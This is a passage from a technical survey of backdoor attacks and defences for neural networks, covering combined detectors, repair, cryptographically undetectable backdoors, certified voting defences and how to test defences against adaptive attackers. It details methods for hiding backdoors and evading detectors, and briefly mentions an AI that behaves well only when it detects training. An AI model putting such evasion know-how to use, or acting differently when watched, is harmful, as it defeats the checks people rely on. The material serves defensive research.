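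### One attack on three detectors

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) showed how an attacker can make several checks fail on the same input. The study concerns adversarial examples, not backdoors. It combined three detectors that different teams had designed independently. One is a classifier trained to recognise adversarial images, another does the same from the network's internal activations, and the last checks whether the final hidden layer's activations look like those of normal images. The combined defence rejects an image if any detector flags it.

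The attacker begins by merging the detectors into one. Let each detector give a score that is positive when it flags an image x, and let D(x) be the highest of the three scores. The attacker then adds an imaginary class, "flagged", to the classifier and gives it the score

(D(x) + 1) × (highest score of any real class)

As long as the highest real-class score is positive, the extended classifier outputs "flagged" when D(x) is positive, because the score for "flagged" is then larger than that of every real class, and outputs a real class when D(x) is negative. An ordinary attack that makes the extended classifier output a wrong real class will therefore evade all three detectors at once.

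In experiments by He and colleagues, fooling an undefended CIFAR-10 network took an average image change of 0.11, and fooling the network and all three detectors took 0.18. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The increase is about 60%, but 0.18 still corresponds to a typical pixel change of less than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

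They also built adversarial images against one detector at a time and measured how often these fooled the others.

| Images built to fool | Fooled the image classifier | Fooled the activation classifier | Fooled the last-layer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Activation classifier | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Last-layer test | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Images that fool either classifier nearly always fool the last-layer test too, so that test adds almost nothing. Few images that fool the last-layer test also fool the classifiers, as the bottom row shows. The merged attack succeeded despite this small overlap because it searched for images that all three detectors accept. A defender who saw only the bottom row could therefore wrongly conclude that the detectors complement one another well.

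Choosing complementary parts did not prevent this. He et al. also attacked feature squeezing, which compares the network's predictions for an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. On MNIST, evading the combination took a change 23% larger than evading colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, it took a smaller change than evading colour reduction alone (0.60 compared with 0.95), so the attack on colour reduction alone had probably not found the smallest change that would work.

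These results apply most directly to several input checks run side by side. The attacker in the study knows the network and all its detectors, and can adjust an image until every detector accepts it. A supply-chain attacker has a similar advantage, since they can test a model against any published defence before releasing it. A data-only attacker lacks this advantage because they commit to a dataset before training.

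### When checks make opposite demands

Checks at different stages may also place conflicting demands on an attacker. Fenaux and colleagues relied on such a conflict in federated learning, where small malicious updates more easily evade outlier detection but large ones more easily survive retraining. Lukas and Kerschbaum looked for a similar conflict in image classifiers when the attacker can only poison data. They expected that more poisoned samples would make a backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect.

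They measured both effects with defences of their own. The repair fine-tunes the model on clean images to minimise

classification loss + λ₁·(similarity to the old latent representations) + λ₂·(distance from the old weights)

The defence looks for a repaired model that has nearly the same weights as the original but represents images differently. Clean images keep the new representations tied to the right classes, but nothing does the same for triggered images. The detector then searches for a pattern that fools the original model but not the repaired one. This avoids a weakness of *Neural Cleanse*, which often settles on a pattern that would fool any model.

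Lukas and Kerschbaum define detectability as the AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a BadNets attack with five poisoned images had an ASR of 69% and a detectability of 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 20 images, the ASR was 99% and the detectability 0.80. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 100 poisoned images gave an ASR of 3% and a detectability of 0.57, while 4,000 gave 93% and 0.96. Removing a CIFAR-10 backdoor also reduced clean accuracy more when the attacker had poisoned more images, by about one percentage point for ten images and nearly two for 2,000.

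The conflict is clearest in the table comparing attacks on ImageNet, where the defender has clean images equal to 1% of the training set. Refool uses reflections, like those in a window, as its trigger.

| Attack on ImageNet | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97% | 20% | 0.97 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 56% | 44% | 0.95 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 75% | 48% | 1.00 |
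| Refool | 74% | 3% | 1.00 |
| Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) | 46% | 7% | 0.55 |
| WaNet | 20% | 2% | 0.63 |

The three backdoors that resisted repair were easy to detect, and repair removed the two that were hard to detect. But those two, especially WaNet, had worked poorly even before repair, and a weak backdoor is both harder to detect and easier to remove. Each round of detection also used only three clean models and three backdoored ones per attack. With clean images equal to 2.5% of the training set, repair alone cut every attack's success rate to 5% or less, so the defender no longer needed the detector.

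On CIFAR-10, almost all the protection came from the repair, even with little clean data. With 500 clean images, it cut the success rate of all six attacks to 4% or less, while detectability was only between 0.65 and 0.76. Detection was more useful on CLIP, a large model that links images with text. The detector found backdoors reliably there, but they were harder to repair, and removing one fully could lower accuracy by up to eight percentage points.

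### Who can escape the conflict

Lukas and Kerschbaum then attacked their own defences in two ways. For a data-only attacker, they split the trigger into eight pieces, put one piece on each poisoned training image and used several together at test time. The repair left a weak link between each piece and the target class, so combining pieces still gave an ASR of at least 35%, even when the defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training set. But the detector found these models easily.

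The other attack requires control of training. It alternates between updating a small, randomly chosen subset of the weights on triggered images and updating all the weights on clean images. The repair assumes that a clean model lies close to the backdoored one. This attack breaks that assumption by concentrating the whole backdoor in a few weights, which would have to change a lot to remove it. After repair, at least 75% of triggered images were still classified as the target class, and detectability was no higher than 0.66, so the attacker largely avoided the conflict between surviving repair and evading detection.

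The two defences are also not fully independent. The detector looks for a pattern that works on the original model and fails on the repaired one, so it may miss a backdoor precisely because the backdoor survives the repair. Lukas and Kerschbaum instead attribute the low detectability mainly to the trigger, an adversarial pattern that their detector had already struggled to find in Turner and colleagues' attack. Lukas and Kerschbaum's data-only attack also shows that a backdoor can survive the repair and still be easy to detect. A detector that did not depend on the repair would be a better test of whether surviving the repair conflicts with evading detection.

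Lukas and Kerschbaum found no data-only attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair, and the data-only version of Grond failed too. This is encouraging for defenders who train their own models, but in both cases the same researchers designed the attack and chose the defences, and neither team searched for long. There is much less evidence that combining checks works against supply-chain attackers. However, the two successful attacks hide the backdoor in opposite ways. Grond spreads it over many channels, while the other attack packs it into a few weights. Grond has not been tested against the repair that looks for a nearby clean model, and the other attack has not been tested against CLP. Using both repairs might force an attacker to choose between the two ways of hiding, unless a backdoor in weights scattered at random through the network can evade both repairs.

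## What has been proved about detecting backdoors

Most of the defences described so far fail against at least one attack designed to evade them. These failures do not prove that detection must fail, because a better defence might have withstood the same attack. Theorems can settle whether detection is possible in a precisely defined setting, and the answer depends on what the attacker controls and what the defender may assume.

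### Triggers and natural features

To find poisoned images, a defender has to tell a trigger from the ordinary features of the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack.

In one example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to an image from another class then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". Yet a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat could plausibly appear in a photo collection, so there is no obvious reason for a filter to delete it.

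A model can respond to a natural pattern as it would to a backdoor trigger, even if nobody poisoned its training data. For example, adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10. It is impossible to tell from the dataset alone whether an attacker planted such a pattern.

These examples illustrate the claim but do not formally prove it. They rule out a detector that works for every trigger and every dataset, but a defender who knows more about the data may still succeed. They also support the second step of the argument against single-stage defences, since any detector relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate.

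Khaddaj and colleagues therefore look for an assumption that is expensive to violate. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on samples with some feature when it has trained on k other samples with that feature. The margin measures how strongly the model favours the labelled class. The feature's strength is the effect of one more sample:

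s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

For the trigger, g must be low with no poisoned samples, or the trigger would work without the attacker's help, and high with all of them, or the attack would fail. It must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between, and an attacker who flattens the rise weakens the backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a natural feature with as many samples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. These constraints give the defender limited protection, because a weaker backdoor can still do harm.

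The argument also doesn't establish where the steep rise occurs. To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. In one of eight setups, with 5% of the images poisoned, each half contained more poison than the backdoor needed, so one more sample made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was close to zero, and the AUROC for separating poisoned from clean images was only 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets raised the AUROC to 0.99. A defender who does not know the poison rate might have to try several subset sizes.

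The filter estimates how much each training sample raises the model's margin on every other sample. It then searches for groups of samples that strongly raise one another's margins, and deletes the samples that appear in these groups most often, usually 10% of the dataset. Without a defence, the models classified 10.7% to 75.6% of triggered test images correctly. After filtering and retraining, they classified 83.1% to 85.1% correctly, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. But all eight setups used standard dirty-label or clean-label attacks, so the results do not show how much an adaptive attacker would have to give up.

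### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

A supply-chain attacker is not limited to natural-looking triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

One backdoor construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a feasible amount of time.

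1. The company adds a signature checker, with the public key, to the finished model.
2. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as its signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the model answers as usual.
4. To activate the backdoor, the company signs an applicant's data and writes the signature into those digits.

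Finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would require forging a signature. No efficient black-box test can do that by submitting inputs and observing outputs. Searching for the trigger also fails, even if the defender can read the weights. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones, so blocking known triggers would not stop the attacker. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

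Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged whatever the loss. Fine-tuning would then not affect the backdoor. However, the construction does not disguise the signature checker, so someone who inspects the weights might notice it.

Their other construction withstands inspection of the weights, but only for a restricted training method called random Fourier features. The resulting model has one hidden layer and computes

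output = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Honest training draws the vectors gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker instead draws the gᵢ so that, for a secret vector s, every product gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn. Because cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term changes sign, and so does the output.

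Without s, no efficient test can distinguish these vectors from honestly generated ones, provided that certain lattice problems are hard. These problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and much post-quantum cryptography is based on them. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ordinary ReLU neurons relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction of unusually high variance that involves only a few coordinates. If these assumptions hold, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE must fail against both constructions.

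The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who verified every step of training would still receive a backdoored model unless they also controlled the randomness. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can recover s by subtracting one from the other, a weakness that the signature version lacks.

### What the proofs leave open for ordinary networks

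Goldwasser and colleagues call their 2022 white-box result a proof of concept. They leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random weights could survive gradient descent on every layer, which is how developers normally train a network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* identifies two further obstacles. The proof compares the suspect weights with a known random distribution, which does not exist for a pre-trained network, and it does not cover signals that pass through several layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work did not settle whether white-box undetectability is possible for general models.

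Other researchers have shown how to plant undetectable backdoors in arbitrary networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that any two with the same behaviour become impossible to tell apart. This technique is still far too inefficient for practical use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this approach requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary models do not have.

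Bogdanov and colleagues prove a limit on detecting backdoors in deep networks without obfuscation. They assume that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and that the inputs are whole numbers. The attacker again changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated. If that layer compresses n inputs to m values, the backdoored and honest models differ statistically by roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. No test can distinguish the models better than this difference allows, however much computing power it uses.

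This backdoor gives the attacker a secret vector z such that the network produces almost the same output for x and x + z, for every input x. An attacker could use it to make two different faces match, for example, but not to send an input to a chosen class, such as making a stop sign register as a speed-limit sign. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the earlier construction with random Fourier features. Someone without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides, so that backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

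All these attackers control more than the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result that favours the defender when the attacker controls only the data. Suppose the rule that decides which inputs are triggers affects training only through the labels of the poisoned data. If the victim's training procedure learns this rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

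The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are usually the hardest thing to get. It covers reconstructing the trigger rule, but not detecting or removing a backdoor. It also requires the inputs used to train and test the backdoor to follow the same distribution. It doesn't appear to cover Adaptive-Blend, because the attacker uses weaker triggers in training than at test time.

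### A game for detecting triggers

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies detection at the inference stage as a game. The game involves a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from the class.
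2. A random draw from that distribution picks one input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and must decide which.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's best probability of winning is about

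1 − constant × d × ε

or one half, whichever is larger. Suppose d is 100 and the constant is 1. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the defender fails about once in 10,000 games. If it changes one in 100, the defender can do no better than guess.

To check a suspect input, the defender uses the suspect function to label a small random sample of inputs, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions' answers on the suspect input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most about a one-in-five chance of including any input on which f and f* disagree. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

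That method can take exponential time. But Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient detector also exists for that class. The converse does not hold in general, and detection can be much faster than learning, as with decision trees. If inputs are uniformly random, each step down a tree halves the share of inputs that get that far, so about one in a billion reaches a leaf 30 steps down. A backdoor that changes very few answers must involve a deep leaf, so the defender only needs to check how deep the suspect input goes.

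The other extreme is the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient detector for this class does noticeably better than guessing. Large neural networks can simulate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient detector can be guaranteed to work on all networks.

The game also favours the defender more than most real attacks do, because its trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could make the clean and backdoored cases look alike, and defence would be impossible. Real attackers do choose it, and a stop sign with a Post-it note is not a random draw from ordinary traffic photographs. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in the case that motivates their work, an AI system that learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of being in training. Nothing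 ensures that the trigger is random in that case, and they doubt that a defence based on learning would help against behaviour that was itself learned.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe defences that remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their approach comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors.

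Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so the user can repeat this with new values of u and take the most common result, which is almost always the correct sum, without knowing which inputs cause errors.

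Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models that predict a number, when the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe prediction for an input x*, the defender

1. picks two random points on a straight line through x*, in such a way that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input
2. asks the model for its predictions at both points
3. extends the line through those predictions to x*
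4. repeats this several times and takes the median.

The attacker can corrupt the model's answer at x* and everywhere near it, but corrupting most random points would ruin the model's average accuracy, which the defender can check. The method needs no training data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input features. The number of samples needed to train a new linear model grows at least in proportion to the number of features.

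Extending the line magnifies errors. If the error on most inputs is at most δ/(20n), where n is the number of input features, the basic guarantee limits the error at x* to δ. With 100 features, an error of 0.001 could grow to 2. A refined version of the guarantee reduces the magnification if the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials, the magnification grows exponentially with the degree.

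The 2024 paper also shows how to produce an entire clean model when the true labels are close to certain Boolean functions, including shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which components of the function matter, then estimates their sizes from trusted data.

These guarantees assume nothing about the model beyond its accuracy, so they hold even for backdoors that no efficient test can detect. However, they require the true answers to follow a simple mathematical form, which no one would expect of the relationship between an image's pixels and its content. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their evidence for practical use as preliminary. They suggest looking for other kinds of data with a suitable structure and using the model's weights as well as its answers.

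A simpler defence averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that this works if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and raising the noise to match eventually makes the model useless on clean inputs.

### Guarantees from voting

Certified defences offer the strongest protection against an adaptive attacker who controls only data. They guarantee that a prediction will stay the same after any training-set change up to a stated size. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such a guarantee by voting.

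1. A fixed rule assigns each training sample to one of k parts, using only the content of that sample.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each part.
3. At test time, every model votes and the class with the most votes wins.

Inserting or deleting a sample changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 200 models vote 140 to 60 for "stop sign" over "speed limit". Each vote that switches narrows the lead by two, so after 39 switches "stop sign" still wins by 101 to 99. A fortieth switch produces a tie, which a fixed rule may decide either way. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay the same after any 39 insertions or deletions. Altering a sample counts as deleting one and inserting another, possibly in different parts, so the guarantee covers only 19 altered samples.

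Even if the attacker knows the assignment rule, the training method and every clean sample, and chooses which part each poisoned sample falls into, each sample can still affect only one vote. The guarantee also does not depend on what the trigger looks like or what traces it leaves in the network.

Voting can protect against backdoors, but only if the trigger does not work on a model trained without poison, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes explicit. It cannot protect against the tennis ball, because clean models already respond to the ball. It also does not help someone who downloads a model from a supply-chain attacker.

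An attacker can still exceed the budget. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi, and its last column shows the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half the test images are guaranteed to still be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
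| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |

On CIFAR-10, a budget of nine changes covers only four altered images, far fewer than the 150 payload samples in Adaptive-Blend. Even this small guarantee lowers accuracy on clean images, where ordinary networks in earlier tests scored above 90%. With 50 parts, each model trains on only about 1,000 images and is right 56% of the time on its own. Using more parts raises the highest possible guarantee, which is about k/2 for k parts, but makes each model less accurate and the votes closer.

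Khaddaj and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption about the clean data. Voting works well only if the important features appear in so many samples that every part contains enough of them, but many useful features are rare in real datasets.

An attack that exceeds the budget is no longer covered by the guarantee, but it may still fail. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can choose a different set of poisoned samples for each test image, whereas a real backdoor has to work on many images with one set. The true resistance may therefore be higher than the table shows, but the extra resistance is unproven and can't be relied on.

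The guarantees are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this version has a clean accuracy of 89.02% and tolerates 392 changed labels. But the guarantee does not cover an attacker who also adds a trigger to the training images, as nearly all the attacks described here do.

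*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantees by letting each sample contribute to several models in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that better voting schemes may bring only limited further gains. If its conjecture is true, this method and the one it improves on are already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided they use the learning algorithm that needs the least data. Larger improvements would then have to come from models that learn well from fewer samples.

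Two papers calculate guarantees more precisely by examining how the models learn. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) measures how many changed labels each voting model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to flip its vote. This gives stronger guarantees with far fewer parts, but only against changed labels and for sufficiently wide networks. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies standard training, without voting, against a broad class of poisoning attacks. Within its assumptions, it certifies exactly the cases that are safe.

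## How to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

Few defences come with a proof, so most of the evidence for them is failed attacks. Random testing adds little evidence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests of that system would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker searches for failures, so the tester has to search for them too. The paper is about adversarial examples, but most of its advice also applies to backdoors.

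### The procedure

1. Fix the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and controls.
2. Write down every assumption the defence makes about the attack.
3. Turn each assumption into a number that the attacker can lower.
4. Build an attack that lowers the number and keeps the backdoor.
5. Check that the attack works on a model with no defence.
6. Run the whole defence and measure the ASR, the clean accuracy and the false positive rate.

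The first step is to state a claim that an experiment can test, such as that an attacker who knows the defence but can poison only 500 CIFAR-10 images reaches an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 10%. "Safe against backdoors" is too vague to test.

The second and third steps depend on the defence. The table gives four examples.

| Defence | Assumption | Number for the attacker to lower |
|---|---|---|
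| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned and clean samples have very different latent representations | Distance between the two averages |
| *Neural Cleanse* | The target class needs an unusually small mask | Gap between its mask size and the median |
| STRIP | The trigger decides the output whatever image it is blended with | Difference in entropy between clean and triggered images |
| CLP | The backdoor uses unusually sensitive channels | Highest channel norm, relative to the layer's average |

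In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri apply these steps to a pruning repair published with *Neural Cleanse*. Once the defender has recovered a trigger, the repair compares each neuron's average activation on clean and triggered inputs and prunes the neurons with the largest difference. It assumes that the backdoor's neurons show a large difference, but shrinking a neuron's activations shrinks the difference by the same factor. The attacker therefore runs the repair on an ordinary backdoored model to see which neurons it prunes, then retrains the model with a penalty that shrinks those neurons' activations to a hundred-thousandth or a millionth of their original size. The later layers learn to respond to the weaker signal, and the repair prunes other neurons first.

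The fifth step guards against an attack that fails for reasons unrelated to the defence. When Abad and colleagues ran detectors on MNIST models, two of their attacks, Narcissus and AdvDoor, hardly worked even without a defence, so it was reasonable that the detectors didn't flag those models.

### The supply-chain attacker's loss

An attacker who controls training can put the number from the third step directly into the loss, which then has the same three parts as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's:

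total loss = (loss on clean inputs) + β·(loss on triggered inputs) + λ·E

E is the number the attacker wants to lower, and β and λ are weights. When λ is 0, this is an ordinary backdoor attack. If λ is too small, the defence still works, and if it is too large, the model may lose the backdoor or its clean accuracy. Tan and Shokri used λ values from 10 to 50 in their discriminator attack, depending on the network and dataset. An attack that fails at one value of λ is therefore only weak evidence that the defence works.

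Training can lower E only if E has a useful gradient. Many defences include steps without one, such as sorting samples or assigning them to clusters. Athalye and colleagues solved this problem for adversarial examples by using the real step to compute the output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient.

E must also reflect how well the attack evades the defence. If a filter detects differences in both the average and the spread of latent representations, but E measures only the difference in averages, an attacker could bring E to zero and still be caught. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls a loss consistent if improving it always makes the attack stronger. It found that many designers had tested their defences with inconsistent losses, so even a perfect search for the best loss could have failed to produce a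 working attack.

### Why the data-only attacker has a harder problem

A data-only attacker cannot add E to the victim's loss. They have to choose a set of poisoned samples P so that the model the victim later trains on it, F(P), has a low value of

(loss of F(P) on triggered inputs) + λ·E(F(P))

The attacker has to train a whole model to evaluate one set of poisoned samples, P, exactly. To improve P, they have to work out how each change to the samples would alter the trained model. They may also have to guess the victim's network and settings, and they cannot know its random starting weights. A substitute model helps only if the victim's model learns in a similar way.

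Attackers therefore tend to change the data in ways that should lower E on many networks. Adaptive-Blend is a good example for testers to follow because its designers explained why each change should help and then removed the changes one at a time.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tests an attacker who has all the clean data and knows the network's design, but cannot interfere with training. The defence assumes that networks learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones, so the attacker tries to create samples that the network learns slowly. The attack success rate was 99.99% without the defence, which shows that the backdoor worked, and 0% with it. A tester should also measure whether the network learned the poisoned samples more slowly, because if it did not, the attack has not challenged the assumption.

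A defence that uses two checks needs to be tested against an attack on both at once. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) examines training images with the suspect model and with CLIP, the image-and-text model mentioned earlier. Its main experiments assume that attackers do not know about the defence. An appendix describes two informed attacks, each aimed at one of the two models. An attacker who knows the whole defence would look for samples that fool both models at once, as the attack by He and colleagues did with three detectors.

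Some designers describe an adaptive attack but do not run it. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter called BaDLoss. It records how the loss on each training sample changes during a trial run, and removes the 40% of samples whose records differ most from those of 250 trusted samples. An attacker who knows this would create poisoned samples whose loss changes like that of clean ones. Alex and colleagues argue that this would take too many training runs to be practical.

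Designers have overestimated the computation an attack needs before. One defence against adversarial examples resized and padded each image at random. Its designers dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of the random choices and reduced accuracy to 0%. Training many models takes far more computation than altering an image, so the argument that an attack is impractical is stronger for BaDLoss. But Alex and colleagues also mention a simpler attack, which adjusts the trigger's strength until the loss on poisoned samples matches the loss on clean ones. A few trial runs might be enough to test this attack.

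### Measuring the result

A defence can achieve a low ASR by ruining the model, so a tester has to report clean accuracy as well. On CIFAR-10, with several attacks in the training set, BaDLoss lowered clean accuracy from 91.76% to 88.43%. Comparing false positive rates by class size shows damage to rare classes that overall accuracy would hardly reveal. On the GTSRB traffic sign dataset, BaDLoss removed 95.1% of the poisoned images, but also 25.5% of the clean images in the largest classes and 52.5% of those in the smallest.

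A detector also needs a threshold that the defender could set in advance. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) examined MNTD, a detector trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. MNTD's designers reported high AUROCs, which measure only how well a detector ranks models. When Qiu and colleagues set the threshold using the detector's training models, it classified about 50% of new models correctly, no better than guessing. The new models were trained under different settings, which shifted all their scores.

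A defence also needs to be tested over several runs. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets experiment ten times and found that the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy was mostly stable. Alex and colleagues report two different average ASRs for BaDLoss on CIFAR-10, 7.98% and 11.35%, apparently with the same settings.

### Report the worst attack

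Suppose a tester runs three attacks on a defence and measures attack success rates of 5%, 8% and 70%. The average is about 28%, but the defence has failed, because an attacker who knows the results will use the third attack. The tester could also lower the average to about 12% by adding seven more attacks that succeed 5% of the time, without making the defence any stronger.

For adversarial examples, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it. This is right when the attacker can choose an attack for each image. A backdoor attacker can do so only if one model contains several backdoors. If two triggers in the same model each work on 60% of inputs, choosing between them for each input could raise the attack success rate to as much as 100%. If the triggers are in separate models, the attacker has to commit to one model, so the right figure is 60%.

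Alex and colleagues tested models with several backdoors by putting up to seven attacks into one training set, with at most one trigger per image. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after BaDLoss. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet with ten easily recognised classes.

| Dataset | Average ASR, no defence | Average ASR, BaDLoss | Highest ASR, BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 8.0% | 33.5% |
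| GTSRB | 89.2% | 10.3% | 49.3% |
| Imagenette | 72.8% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| ImageNet | 88.6% | 15.6% | 46.0% |

The averages in the abstract are a large improvement on the other defences that preserved accuracy. But on every dataset, at least one backdoor still worked on a third or more of the inputs. On CIFAR-10 that backdoor was a pattern of faint stripes, and BaDLoss lowered its ASR only from 45.4% to 33.5%.

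Several attacks at once can also defeat a defence that stops each of them alone. On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures cut the ASR of a blended dimple pattern to 1.9% when it was the only attack, but left it at 99.8% when all seven attacks were present. A defence that removes a fixed number of samples may use its whole quota on one attack. An attacker who knows this could add a conspicuous backdoor as a decoy for a subtler one.

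One attack can make another more effective, even without a defence. On GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% alone and 93% alongside five other attacks. A tester who had discarded it at the fifth step would have missed this. The combined test can also be easier for a defence. With BaDLoss, a blended noise pattern on GTSRB had an ASR of 67.3% when it was the only attack and 10.3% when the others were present. A tester therefore needs to run the attacks both separately and together.

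### Adaptive tests can be weak

Research on adversarial examples shows that passing an adaptive test may prove little. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences faced such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined 13 defences from leading conferences, most of which had been tested by their own designers with adaptive attacks, and broke all 13. The attacks did not always reduce accuracy to zero, but they always reduced it well below what the designers had claimed. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for the field.

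The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those the designers had tried. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some had attacked every part of a complicated defence when only one or two parts mattered. No single strategy worked against all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Running a standard set of attacks labelled "adaptive" is therefore not an adaptive test.

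A tester can at least check for signs of a weak attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend confirming that a new attack breaks a defence already known to be weak, and that giving the attacker more freedom never lowers the success rate. The second check needs care with backdoors, because adding poisoned samples can make an attack easier to detect. The limit on poisoned samples should therefore be a maximum that the attacker need not reach. If an attacker allowed up to 1,000 samples does worse than one allowed 150, the tester has not searched properly for the best attack, since the first attacker could also have used 150.

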